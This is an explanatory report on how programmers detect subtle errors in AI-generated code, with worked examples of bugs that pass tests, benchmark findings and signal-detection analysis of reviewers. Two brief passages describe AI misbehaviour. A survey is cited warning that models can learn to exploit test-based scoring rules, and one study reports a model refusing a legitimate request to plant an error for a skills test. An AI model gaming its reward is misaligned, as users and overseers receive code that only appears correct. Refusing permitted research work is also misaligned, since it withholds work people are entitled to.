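# How well programmers find subtle errors in AI-generated code that looks correct

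## What it means to find an error in code that looks right

In code review, one programmer reads another's change to a program before it goes into use. Reviewers check that the code is readable and fits the rest of the system, and they try to catch errors. AI systems now write a large share of production code, so much of what reviewers read comes from language models. These programs learn from huge collections of text, including source code, and write a continuation of whatever text they receive. The code they write is usually tidy and usually runs, but some of it is wrong.

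Plausible-but-wrong code runs, reads well and passes the available tests, but does not do what its users required. Surface plausibility is the polished, idiomatic look that both correct and faulty code can have, so reviewers have to tell the two apart by other means. Researchers mostly study how well people do this by giving them faulty code and recording what they flag.

### How a language model produces code

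A language model writes code one token at a time. A token is a word, a symbol or a fragment of either. The model calculates how probable each possible next token is given the text so far, adds one of them to the text, and repeats. *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the term "pre-training" for the process by which models learn to do this. The model predicts how pieces of real text continue, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual continuation more probable.

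Developers then train the model further, in a stage that OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* calls post-training. For code, this can include reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. As *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) describes it, a fixed rule scores each attempt, for instance by running tests on it, and training makes high-scoring output more likely.

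Neither pre-training nor later training guarantees correct code. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Spiess, 2025) defines correctness as adherence to a given specification, and the most probable code does not always meet it. Pre-training rewards good prediction, and *Artificial or Just Artful?* (2025) points out that developers add later training because this incentive alone does not secure what the user intended. Rewards based on tests come closer to rewarding correctness, but they cover only what the tests check, and the vibe-coding survey warns that a model can learn to exploit the scoring rule instead of learning the intended behaviour.

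Generated code can therefore contain a fault and still be conventional in every other respect. *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (Spinellis, 2026) gives the same explanation, that a series of probable tokens looks plausible even when the program is faulty.

### What a reviewer has to go on

Much code review happens in pull requests. GitHub's *About pull requests* defines a pull request as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch (a separate line of work) into another. Colleagues see the changed lines and comment on individual ones, while automated checks build the program and run its tests. Once the change has the required approvals and passes the required checks, someone merges it into the project.

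Programmers who change unfamiliar code without AI can't get far unless they understand it first. Spinellis argues that this safeguard disappears when someone reviews an AI-generated change that has already passed the automated checks. Reviewers can approve such a change in the mistaken belief that they understand it, and nothing in the process will correct them. Passing tests are fairly narrow evidence about the code, and they don't show whether the reviewer understands it.

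A function that counts pages shows how narrow. Suppose a website shows search results ten to a page and needs to know how many pages there are. A model writes:

```python
def page_count(items, size):
    return len(items) // size + 1
```

The double slash divides and drops the remainder. With 95 items and a page size of 10, the division gives 9, and the function adds 1 for the leftover five items and correctly returns 10. With 100 items, the division gives exactly 10, but the function still adds 1 and returns 11 pages when only 10 are needed.

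| Items | Function returns | Correct number of pages |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | 10 | 10 |
| 99 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 | 11 | 10 |
| 101 | 11 | 11 |

The function fails only when the number of items is a multiple of 10. With 100 items, the site doesn't crash, but it offers an empty eleventh page. A test with a randomly chosen length has a 90% chance of missing the fault, and three such tests have about a 73% chance (0.9³) of all missing it. It would take 29 random tests to have a 95% chance of triggering the fault at least once, while a tester who thought to try exactly 100 items would need only one test.

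The correct formula is `(len(items) + size - 1) // size`. With a page size of 10, it adds 9 before dividing, which raises the count to at least the next multiple of 10 if the last page is partly filled, but not if every page is full. So 95 items become 104 and 100 items become 109, and both give 10 pages. This formula arguably looks stranger than the faulty one, which has an explanation that sounds right (leftover items need one more page) and gives the right answer when a reader checks it with a number like 95. The two formulas also differ on an empty list, where the faulty one gives one page and the correct one gives none. The site's owner might want one blank page with a "no results" message, so a reviewer can't tell which result is right without knowing the requirement.

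Larger programs can also look correct and be wrong. *MintEval* (2026) tests whether models can turn a trading strategy described in plain language into a program. Of 200 compiled programs from Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 55 did not behave as the requested strategy should. An AI judge, the older Claude Sonnet 4, read the code of all 55 and passed every one. Tests can miss errors too. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 runs in which AI agents, systems that edit and execute code on their own, repaired software in security-focused datasets. It confirmed 170 silent failures that neither passing tests nor review by a language model was enough to detect. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) examined why some generated changes were wrong although they had passed verification. One reason was partial fixes, where a bug needed correcting in several places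 and the model corrected only some of them.

Some of this research uses "silent" in a weaker sense. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) had four models attempt 50 real repair tasks five times each. GPT-5, since superseded, submitted a patch on every run but fixed the bug in only 44% of runs, and on 19 of the tasks all five patches failed. Those patches failed the project's tests, so the errors were silent only to someone who checked just whether the agent had finished. The five wrong patches for a task resembled each other far more than unrelated patches did, which suggests that the model kept repeating a single misreading, and that a reviewer who asked it again and got much the same answer would have had no more reason to trust the patch.

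### Noticing, locating and repairing

"Finding" an error can mean noticing, locating or repairing it, and a programmer can do some of these without the others. Noticing is realising that something is wrong, as when a user complains about an empty last page. Locating is tracing the problem to the `+ 1`. Repairing is replacing the line with one that works. A programmer who has noticed and located the error can still fail to repair it, since just deleting the `+ 1` makes the answer right for 100 items but wrong for 95.

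Experiments differ in whether they test noticing, locating or repairing an error. In a study of 917 students on an introductory programming course, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, warned participants that the model was likely to make mistakes and showed them the test cases that the code had failed. The students then had to fix it. Success on this task mainly measures locating and repairing, because the failed tests had already shown the students that the code was wrong. A reviewer looking at a pull request that passes all its tests has no such signal, but the repair may take only a minute once the reviewer suspects the right line.

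Trust ratings and reading time do not show whether a programmer found the error, because someone can distrust a piece of code, read it slowly and still miss the fault. *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009), an older inspection experiment, separately recorded the share of known defects that reviewers found, the minutes they spent, and the number of false positives they reported. Later work does not always keep these measures separate.

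### Seeded and natural bugs

To count missed errors, experimenters have to know where the errors are, so they usually put some into the code deliberately. These are called seeded bugs. The 2009 experiment used them, and so did *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026), in which each participant reviewed four snippets containing four, two, two and no seeded bugs.

Researchers who seed errors in code know how many there are, can give every participant the same fault, and can use a correct version of the same code as a comparison. But because they chose the errors, their results don't measure how often people catch the errors that models actually make. A seeded error may be careless enough to stand out from the surrounding code, or subtle enough to be harder to find than any a reviewer meets at work. Four bugs in one snippet is also more than most reviewers expect.

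Even planting the error takes some care. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a test of AI skills in which a model was first told to state a falsehood in its draft. The model refused, and sometimes revealed the planned error by explaining why, so a program inserted errors after the model had replied. Pădurean and colleagues had more success asking a model for errors in code. Whenever the model produced a correct solution, their system asked the same model for five buggy variants and showed the student the first one that compiled but failed the hidden tests. Typical errors were a loop that started one position past the end of an array and a function that returned an index one too high.

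A natural bug is an error that the model made by itself while generating the code. Natural bugs are more realistic than seeded ones because the model wrote both the bug and the code around it, so the variable names and comments may all agree with the mistake. But somebody must first establish that the code is wrong, and they may not find every error. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) addresses this problem with a reference list of known security flaws in real code changes. The list does not contain every flaw, so a reviewer's finding that matches nothing on it may still be correct.

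Natural bugs also turn up more often where the task is hard or the request unclear, which makes them hard to compare with seeded bugs. In the student study, students' first response to a seeded bug succeeded 89.92% of the time, against 51.16% for a natural one. The study cautions against reading this gap as causal. A seeded bug appeared only after the model had produced a correct solution, so the student's request was already good enough and the repair was small. The median edit changed 4 characters, against 24 for natural bugs. On binary addition, the task students completed least often, 93% of the model's first responses contained natural bugs and under 4% contained seeded ones.

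Researchers use the two designs to answer different questions, and some use both. According to *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), McAleese and colleagues did so in 2024 when they evaluated models trained to criticise code.

### Missing errors and objecting too rarely

The share of faulty changes that reviewers catch does not by itself show how well they can tell good code from bad, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches 100%. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for problems such as hearing a faint tone in noise, separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to report a signal (in code review, an error). *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who must detect wrong outputs from AI systems, and the theory also fits code review well.

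Signal detection theory starts from the hit rate H, which is the share of faulty items that a reviewer flags or rejects, and the false alarm rate F, which is the share of correct items that the reviewer flags or rejects. An experiment can measure F only if it includes correct code. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, calls it a surprisingly common mistake to test people on only faulty or only correct items and then compute an accuracy score.

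The theory supposes that each item gives the reviewer some amount of suspicion. Faulty items arouse more on average, but the two ranges overlap, and the reviewer objects whenever suspicion passes a personal threshold. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of the normal curve, in standard deviations, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d', measures how far apart faulty and correct code are in the reviewer's judgement, and a value of 0 means the reviewer cannot distinguish them. The criterion, c, gives the position of the threshold, and is positive when the reviewer is reluctant to object and negative when the reviewer objects readily.

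| Reviewer | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.09 | 0.29 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.09 | 1.09 | 0.80 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.55 |

Reviewer A catches 50% more faults than reviewer B, but they are equally good at telling faulty code from correct code. B objects less readily, and so also wrongly rejects fewer good changes. Reviewer C catches the same share of faults as B but is worse at telling faulty code from correct code. Reviewers can therefore miss errors because they discriminate poorly or because they are more willing to accept code, and the remedy depends on which. Urging B to be more suspicious could bring B level with A. The same advice would help C catch more faults, but only by making C reject even more correct code. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, factory quality inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift goes on, usually because their threshold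 for rejecting an item has changed.

Overall accuracy does not solve the problem, because which reviewer scores higher can depend on how many of the changes are faulty. If 20 of 100 changes are faulty, A judges 76 correctly and B about 81. If 50 are faulty, A judges 70 correctly and B between 65 and 66, even though neither reviewer has changed.

Nor is a reluctant reviewer necessarily a careless one. The best threshold depends on how common faults are and what each kind of mistake costs, and *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives the rule. Leaving aside any extra value for correct decisions, a reviewer should object once the evidence favours "faulty" over "correct" by a factor of

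β = (share correct / share faulty) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

For a reviewer with a d' of 1.09 in a project where one change in ten is faulty, the best threshold for objecting depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. If the two are equally bad, β is 9, and the reviewer does best by objecting so rarely that they catch only about 7% of the faults. If a miss is nine times as bad, β falls to 1, and the reviewer does best with a threshold at which they catch about 71% of the faults but also reject 29% of the good changes. An experiment in which half the items are faulty and mistakes have no consequences may therefore call for quite a different threshold from the one the reviewer needs at work.

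The measure d' is independent of the threshold only if suspicion follows a normal curve with the same spread for faulty and correct items, and accept-or-reject answers alone cannot test that assumption. In small experiments, a reviewer may catch every fault or none, which makes z infinite. A standard correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of faulty items, so four faults out of four becomes 4.5 out of 5, or 0.90. False alarms are adjusted in the same way. When participants list bugs instead of accepting or rejecting whole items, there is no fixed number of places where they could raise a false alarm, so such studies can report the number of false alarms, as the 2009 experiment did, but not a rate.

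A rejection is a false alarm only if the code was in fact correct, so the measured share of false alarms depends on how the code is labelled. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) studied AI reviewers, which are language models that judge code changes. For one review prompt, and assuming that 10% of programs were faulty, 59.2% of rejections would have been false alarms under the benchmark's audited labels, compared with 34.7% under the rates the study reached after adjudication.

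## Boundary errors, missed edge cases and misread requirements

The faulty page-count function runs without a warning or a crash. Many other errors in generated code are easier to notice because they crash the program or stop it from compiling (being translated into a form the computer can run). Reviewers matter most for the errors that compilers and tests miss.

### What compilers and crashes already reveal

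In *Unreliable in Practice?*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) used a language model to sort 86,726 errors by cause. The errors came from solutions that seven models had written to 1,651 programming-contest problems in C, C++, Java and Rust. Of the faulty programs, 52,669 failed to compile and 34,057 raised an error while running. The sorting model's labels exactly matched human labels on 81% to 91% of the samples that people had also labelled, depending on the programming language and the kind of error.

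The most common compilation errors were missing imports (the program uses a library without loading it) and mismatched types, such as text where a function expects a number. The most common runtime error was reading outside the bounds of a list. These errors are all easy to notice, but removing the error message doesn't make the program correct. When models received feedback on programs with missing imports, they removed the error in about 80% of cases, but only 12.4% of the programs then passed all their tests.

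The study leaves out programs that finished with a wrong answer, because classifying them would require judging what each program should have done. It therefore can't show how common plausible-but-wrong code is. The results do show that a mistake that causes an error in one language can go unreported in another. Numeric overflow, where a result is too large for the space reserved for it, accounted for 2,508 runtime errors in Rust but only 145 in C and 62 in C++. Rust checks for overflow in its debug mode and stops the program, while C and C++ usually continue with a wrong number. One Java program crashed because it tried to access position −1 in a list. In Python, position −1 means the last item, so the same mistake would produce a wrong answer and no error message.

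### How stronger tests expose wrong patches

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real issues (bug reports and change requests) from open-source Python projects. An AI agent reads the issue and writes a patch, which counts as a solution if it passes the project's tests. Developers wrote many of those tests to check their own fix, so a different fix can pass them and still be wrong.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write stronger tests from the issue and the developers' official fix. It first finds the lines of code connected to the fix and adds tests that run any of those lines the existing tests skip. It then has the model write subtly faulty versions of the fix, keeps those that still pass the tests, and writes new tests to reject them.

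An issue from Astropy, an astronomy library, shows how the second stage works. Some data files mark a missing value with the word "NO", and the library needed to accept it in any mix of capitals. The official fix converts the word to capitals before comparing it. The model's faulty version was:

```python
if v == "NO" or v == "no":
```

The existing tests tried only those two spellings, so rejecting it required a new test with "No". The new tests rejected at least one previously passing patch on 198 of the 500 tasks with the first stage alone, and on 251 with both stages. Running a faulty line often doesn't expose the fault. For example, a test of the page-count function with 95 items runs the faulty line and still passes.

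The 30 highest-ranked agents had produced 11,041 passing patches, and the stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%). The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) later counted the published verdicts for all 39 agents and found 2,682 rejections among 14,446 passing patches (18.6%). If these verdicts are correct, nearly one in five "solved" issues had a plausible but wrong patch. The agents date from 2025, so the rate for current models may differ.

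### Five kinds of logic error

Most of the examples below come from patches that passed a project's original tests but failed stronger ones. The bugs occurred naturally, though some of the code shown here is simplified.

An off-by-one error puts a count, index or boundary one place out. Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, needs to remove the current folder from the list of places where Python looks for modules. The folder can appear in that list twice. One agent wrote, in essence:

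```python
first_is_cwd = sys.path[0] in ("", ".", cwd)
if first_is_cwd:
    sys.path.pop(0)              # remove the first item
# then, if a setting suggests another copy:
idx = 1 if first_is_cwd else 2
if sys.path[idx] in ("", ".", cwd):
    sys.path.pop(idx)
```

Removing the first item moves the others up one place, and the line that sets `idx` seems to account for this. But when the list begins with a custom folder, the current folder can be at position 1 (counting from 0) while the code checks position 2. The code finds a different folder there and leaves the list unchanged. The check before the deletion looks careful, but it also prevents any visible error.

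Missed edge cases are unusual but valid inputs that the code doesn't handle. Sphinx, a documentation tool, has to turn expressions such as `A[1, 2]` back into text. An agent's patch joined the items inside the brackets with commas:

```python
return ", ".join(items)
```

The patch is what an experienced Python programmer would write, and it works for any number of items except zero. It turns `A[()]`, which is valid Python with an empty index, into `A[]`, which isn't valid.

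In other patches the code tests the wrong condition or reads the wrong variable. The web framework Django has a "Save as new" button that copies a record. Django showed the button to users with permission to change records, but copying a record adds one, so it should have checked for permission to add. An agent fixed this as follows:

```python
show_button = has_add_permission and has_change_permission and save_as
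```

With the agent's patch, users who are allowed to add records but not change them still can't see the button. The patch looks correct because it includes the variable that the issue called for, and requiring two permissions looks safer than requiring one. *Active-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for agents that look for unreported bugs, has separate categories for incorrect variables and incorrect conditions. Django's original mistake fits the first category, and the agent's patch replaced it with one that fits the second.

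A model can also misread the requirement and write good code for a different problem. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), several agents each wrote the same program from one specification, and the researchers ran the results on a million random test cases. Part of the task called for the smallest circle that contains a set of points. Many agents computed the circle that passes through three points instead, which has a textbook formula:

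```python
radius = a * b * c / (4 * area)   # a, b, c: sides of the triangle
```

For a triangle with no angle above 90 degrees, the circle through the three points is also the smallest circle that contains them. For the points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1), the formula for the circle through all three gives a radius of 2.5, although a circle of radius 2 contains them. If the program only checks whether these points fit inside a circle of a given radius, its answer is wrong only for radii between 2 and 2.5. Because different agents made the same mistake, comparing their programs wouldn't reliably expose it.

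Sometimes the misreading is an unrequested extra. Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2024), in *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code*, describe a function that should return a program's option flags as a space-separated string. OpenAI's early coding model Codex ended it with this line:

```python
return " ".join(sorted(flags))
```

Nobody had asked for sorting. It makes the output tidier, which is probably why it is easy to accept, but the function fails if the flags must stay in their original order.

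Omissions are harder still to see, since there is no faulty line to look at. In another Django task, the patch had to pass a database password to a second program through an environment variable, which must be text:

```python
if passwd:
    env["PGPASSWORD"] = passwd
```

The official fix has `str(passwd)` in the last line, which converts the password to text. Without it, a password stored as a whole number causes an error. The original test used only the password "secret", and 25 patches without the conversion passed it. Code can also omit a permission check or fix only part of a problem. In SymPy, a mathematics library, an agent corrected how one function created new objects but left the same fault in the helper functions it relied on.

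A compiler or similar tool would catch almost none of these errors. A type checker might flag the password, but only if the project declared its types precisely enough. The table shows what else could expose them.

| Error | A typical test | A test that exposes it | What a reader must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong list position | Passes if the current folder comes first | Custom folder first, current folder second | How Python orders the list |
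| Empty index | Passes with one or more items | `A[()]` | That an index can be empty |
| Two permissions | Passes for a user who has both | A user who can add but not change | What the button does |
| Wrong circle | Passes for an equilateral triangle | A wide-angled triangle and a size between the two radii | Which circle the task calls for |
| Sorted flags | Passes if the flags are already in order | Flags out of order | Whether order matters |
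| Unconverted password | Passes with text | A whole number | That the value must be text and might not be |

A reader needs only a knowledge of Python to spot the errors involving the list position and the empty index. The code for the permissions, the circle and the sorted flags is internally consistent, so only someone who knows what it was meant to do can tell that it is wrong.

### When a stronger test asks for too much

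Because the stronger tests are based on the official fix, they can require details of it that were not in the issue. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand, found such tests in 53 and corrected them. One of these tasks was to fix a crash in the testing tool pytest that occurred when it tried to display binary data. The official fix happens to shorten the displayed text to 42 characters, so a generated test rejected any patch that displayed more, even if the patch fixed the crash.

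The published test for the Pylint patch also looks doubtful. It starts with a list containing the current folder, "M" and "N", and appears to expect only "M" at the end. The agent's code would remove the current folder and keep "N", which is a different folder. If that is what the test expects, the patch fails because it keeps "N", not because of its real off-by-one error.

Shen and colleagues measured the problem on 90 Django patches, of which the stronger tests had rejected 60 and accepted 30. They rechecked every label against written rules and changed 11. Eight rejected patches turned out to be correct, mostly because the test depended on a detail such as the name of a helper function or the wording of a message. Three accepted patches turned out to be wrong, because the researchers found an input that the official fix handles and the patch doesn't. For the 52 rejected patches they still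 counted as wrong, they had Claude Opus 5.5 judge whether the issue required the behaviour being tested. The answer was yes for 6, no for 32 and unclear for 14.

These numbers could greatly change the base rate. The stronger tests reject 16.7% of passing Django patches. If the 60 rejected patches in the sample are typical, a tenth of the rejections are for something the issue clearly required, or a third if every unclear case counts. Between about 1.7% and 5.6% of passing Django patches would then be wrong by the terms of their own issue. This is a rough estimate, since a single model made the judgements, no person checked them, and the sample took only one patch per task. It also leaves out errors that the stronger tests miss, such as those in the three accepted patches.

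The text of an issue is arguably too narrow a standard. The Django issue was about passing the password a different way and didn't mention whole numbers, but a maintainer would be unlikely to want the program to fail on one. In contrast, nobody is worse off if pytest displays 50 characters instead of 42. The 18.6% figure includes both kinds of rejection, so maintainers would probably call a smaller share of the patches wrong.

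### Which errors are common

*A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) brings together the research on bug types. It first appeared in December 2025, and its updated version covers 126 studies published up to June 2026.

| Category | Meaning | Studies reporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The code does the wrong thing | 106 |
| Stability | Poor error handling, slowness or code that is hard to maintain | 75 |
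| Syntax | The code breaks the rules of the language | 61 |
| System | Problems with memory, files, databases or permissions | 37 |
| Test | Faults in generated tests | 12 |
| Unspecified | Too little detail to classify | 10 |

Logic errors, described above, were the kind of functional bug that studies reported most often. But the survey counts how many studies reported each kind of bug, so a study that found one logic error and a thousand syntax errors adds one to each row. The table therefore can't show which errors a reviewer is most likely to encounter.

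Tambon and colleagues, whose categories informed the survey's, classified 333 faulty Python functions written by three early models. The table shows four of their ten categories as shares of each model's labels.

| Error | CodeGen | PanGu-Coder | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread request | 22.8% | 24.1% | 15.0% |
| Missed edge case | 5.6% | 19.9% | 23.5% |
| Unrequested extra | 6.6% | 6.4% | 11.8% |
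| Syntax error | 9.1% | 5.0% | 3.3% |

Codex was the strongest of the three models, and a larger share of its errors were missed edge cases rather than broken syntax. But the categories overlap. The two labellers initially disagreed on 75 of the 333 functions, and more than a third of the functions received more than one label. All 333 had also failed their tests, so they do not meet this report's definition of plausible-but-wrong code.

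Yu and colleagues classified 100 patches that passed the original tests but failed stronger ones. They found 47 logic errors, 35 incomplete fixes, 7 type mismatches, 6 boundary violations, 1 off-by-one error and 4 others. They conclude that models have largely solved low-level correctness and that the remaining difficulty is understanding what the code should do. The figures only partly support this, because "incomplete fixes" includes patches that overlook edge conditions. Missed edge cases may therefore be much more common than the 6 boundary violations suggest.

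Still, only one of the errors was an off-by-one error, while such errors were typical of the seeded bugs in the student study by Pădurean and colleagues. If off-by-one errors are this rare among errors that pass a real project's tests, experiments built around them measure a skill that reviewers of such code seldom need.

Newer models make fewer of the errors that tools catch. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, the most recent model, gpt-oss:120b, produced 102 C++ compilation errors, only one of which was a missing import. The other six models produced between 347 and 2,486 errors each. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on server software, found that the small model Qwen3-8B failed 76 times because of missing file paths, compared with 19 times for GPT-5. Logic errors made up a larger share of the stronger models' failures. This doesn't necessarily mean that those models made more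 logic errors, because the share also rises when other errors, such as missing imports, become less common.

Studies from the second half of 2026 suggest that coding agents fail more often from misunderstandings than from a lack of skill. *Failure as a Process* (2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by coding agents and traced 57.9% of the decisive errors to how the agent handled information and 32.8% to a lack of competence. The most common trigger, at 30.7%, was a false premise about the task or the environment.

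*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave ten recent models long chains of change requests. In about one in seven failures, the model left part of the request undone. This share ranged from 8% for GPT-6.1 to 21% for Claude Opus 4.8. In another 11% of failures the new code computed the wrong result, and in 7% it was correct but the relevant part of the program never called it, so a reviewer who read only the new function would find nothing wrong. Tests caught these failures, so the study shows which mistakes recent models make, but not which ones go unnoticed.

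### Which errors people find hard to see

Common errors may still be easy for a reviewer to find. The patches that SWE-ABS rejects had passed a set of tests, but the study did not ask people to review them. Tambon and colleagues came closer by asking 34 people who work with language models to rate how hard each of their ten bug types is to diagnose, from 1 (easy) to 5 (hard). Most types scored below 2. Misread requests and unrequested extras scored higher, and missed edge cases were the only type to score above 3. Respondents considered misread requests the hardest to fix.

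The example of a missed edge case in the survey was a function that checks whether an address refers to the user's own computer:

```python
return host in ['localhost', '127.0.0.1', '::1']
```

The function does not handle the computer's own network name. One respondent knew that the function had missed a case but seems to have picked the wrong one. They said that they too would have forgotten IPv6, the newer format for internet addresses, but the code includes the IPv6 address, `::1`.

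These ratings are opinions about how hard an error would be to find, and the respondents already knew that the code was faulty and what type of fault it had. Only nine of them worked in industry. The survey is a reason to suspect that missed edge cases often escape review, but it doesn't measure how often.

Evidence from real reviews is thin and rarely separates one type of error from another. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a developer described an "insidious" AI-written pull request whose flaw the team noticed only after merging it. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that reviewers often can't recognize subtle logic errors and edge cases. It cites a study of the Mozilla project in which 54% of reviews missed bugs in approved changes, though that figure covers bugs in general.

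*Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) examined bug fixes that AI agents had written and projects had merged. An automated analyser found fewer bugs in these fixes than problems such as duplicated text and needless complexity, but it often placed the bugs in its most severe category. The bugs had passed whatever review the projects carried out. But such an analyser finds only patterns it has rules for, and no general rule could specify that Django's "Save as new" button needs one permission instead of two.

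## Invented functions, misused libraries and nonexistent packages

Some mistakes with libraries (ready-made code that other programs use) are much easier to catch than logic errors because software can check whether a function exists, but others are just as hard. A library's API (application programming interface) is the set of functions it offers and the parameters (inputs and options) each one accepts. A hallucinated API is a nonexistent function, parameter or package that a model uses.

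### Why models invent names

Library authors try to name things consistently. In the Python library scikit-learn, a tool called `CountVectorizer` counts the words in a text, and its options include `stop_words` (words to ignore) and `token_pattern` (what counts as a word). Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, give an example of generated code that uses it:

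```python
cv = CountVectorizer(stop_words='english', punctuation_pattern=r'\W')
```

The option `punctuation_pattern` doesn't exist, but it follows the library's style and describes something a user might want. A model that generates probable tokens one at a time can easily produce such a name. A model writing from memory has no list of real options to check the name against, but an agent can run the code or read the documentation.

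Packages, the units in which programmers download libraries, can also cause confusion because their install names may differ from the names used in code. To use the image library OpenCV in Python, programmers install `opencv-python` but write `import cv2`. Churilov (2026) suggests in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* that models from different companies make the same mistakes because they were trained on tutorials that use such informal names. Models may also apply a naming convention where it doesn't hold. The name `@ember/service` looks like an installable JavaScript package, but it refers to a part of the web framework Ember that comes only inside the main package.

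### Real functions from the wrong version, or for the wrong job

Some names that look invented are merely out of date. Miranda-Pena and colleagues give this line as an example of an imaginary parameter. The task was to draw a stem plot, a chart with a thin line for each value, and to make it horizontal:

```python
plt.stem(x, y, use_line_collection=True)
```

Matplotlib, a plotting library, used to support this option. It became the default in version 3.3.0 (*API Changes for 3.3.0*), and support for it ended in version 3.8.0 (*API Changes for 3.8.0*). The line runs in older versions and raises an error in newer ones. Even when it runs, it is plausible but wrong, because nothing in it makes the chart horizontal. When the researchers restricted the model to documented options, the outdated option disappeared but the chart was still vertical.

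A model can also choose a real, current function that does the wrong job. *Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models* (Zhuo, He and colleagues, 2025) describes code that needed the length of a vector to find the farthest point. The model called `np.abs`, which only removes minus signs. For the vector (3, −4), `np.abs` returns (3, 4), but the length is 5.

### When each error comes to light

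In statically checked languages such as Java, C, C++ and Rust, a compiler examines the whole program before any of it runs, so it rejects a call to an unknown function even on a line that the program would almost never reach. In the contest programs that Nogueira and colleagues collected, the standard prompt led to 1,845 compilation errors from undeclared functions and 1,043 from nonexistent fields or methods. Some of the undeclared functions were probably helpers that the model left out. Even with the compiler's message, models fully corrected only 7.9% of the programs with undeclared functions, so an unknown name can be a sign of more serious errors.

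Python looks up most names only when it reaches the line that uses them. In this example, the program reads its settings from a text in the JSON format and has a fallback for damaged text:

```python
try:
    settings = json.loads(text)
except json.JSONDecodeError:
    settings = json.loads_lenient(text)   # no such function
```

The program starts normally and passes every test that uses valid text. It crashes the first time someone gives it a damaged file, which may be months later. The crash is at least easy to notice, and the error message names the missing function. But if the surrounding code catches all errors and continues with empty settings, the program keeps running and shows no error.

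An invented parameter normally causes an error too, unless the function ignores unknown parameters. Until version 3.8, Matplotlib's `tripcolor` function ignored extra arguments. The library also accepted an arrow setting called `frac` without raising an error, although the setting had stopped affecting the picture in version 1.5.

Type checkers such as Mypy and Pyright examine Python code without running it, often while the programmer is typing, but they catch only some of these errors. Miranda-Pena and colleagues inspected 600 failures they had classed as library hallucinations, 200 from each of three benchmarks. At least one of the two tools flagged 57% on the first benchmark, 19% on the second and 23% on the third, but for the right reason in only 38%, 4% and 10% of cases. The researchers judged that even ideal tools of this kind would catch at most 77%, 70.5% and 48.5%. One obstacle is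 incomplete type information. NumPy's `random.choice` needs a one-dimensional list, but its type information doesn't specify the number of dimensions, so the tools accept a list of pairs that causes an error when the code runs.

| Error | Java | Python | What can hide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented function or parameter | In the editor or at compilation | When the line runs, or earlier with a type checker | Untested lines, code that catches all errors, functions that ignore unknown options |
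| Invented package | When the build downloads its libraries | At installation, or at import if nobody installs it | Someone has published a package with that name |
| Function from another version | At compilation, if the name or types have changed | When the line runs | The tests use a different version from the finished product |
| Real function used wrongly | At compilation only if the types don't fit | When the wrong result matters, if anyone notices | The result looks reasonable |

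### Valid calls that fail later

In Java, the function `File.createNewFile()` creates an empty file. It can fail with an error called an `IOException`, for example when the folder doesn't exist. Zhong and Wang (2023), in *Can LLM Replace Stack Overflow?*, include it among 18 Java functions and classes that programmers often misuse. A careless version might look like this:

```java
void prepareReport(String path) throws IOException {
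    File file = new File(path);
    file.createNewFile();
}
```

Java code that can throw an `IOException` won't compile unless it either catches the error or declares that it passes it on. Adding `throws IOException` lets the code compile, but leaves the error to be handled by whichever code calls `prepareReport`. The function works on the developer's computer, where the folder exists, but fails on a server without the folder. If no other code handles the error, the task stops.

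If the file already exists, `createNewFile()` returns `false` and raises no error, although Deaconu, Gupta and colleagues (2026) write in *Do Influence Tactics Matter?* that such code can also crash in this case. The code above ignores the return value, so the program may add today's figures to yesterday's report. Adding an exception handler that only prints a message may not help, because the program then continues without its file, which can be harder to notice than a crash.

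Zhong and Wang asked models 1,208 Java questions from the programming forum Stack Overflow and checked the answers against 41 rules for using Java functions. GPT-4 broke a rule in 62.09% of all its answers, or 68.81% of those that compiled. People still quote the 62% figure, but it describes a 2023 model on deliberately difficult questions, because the researchers kept only those for which a human answer on the forum had misused the function. Breaking a rule also doesn't mean the program would fail in practice.

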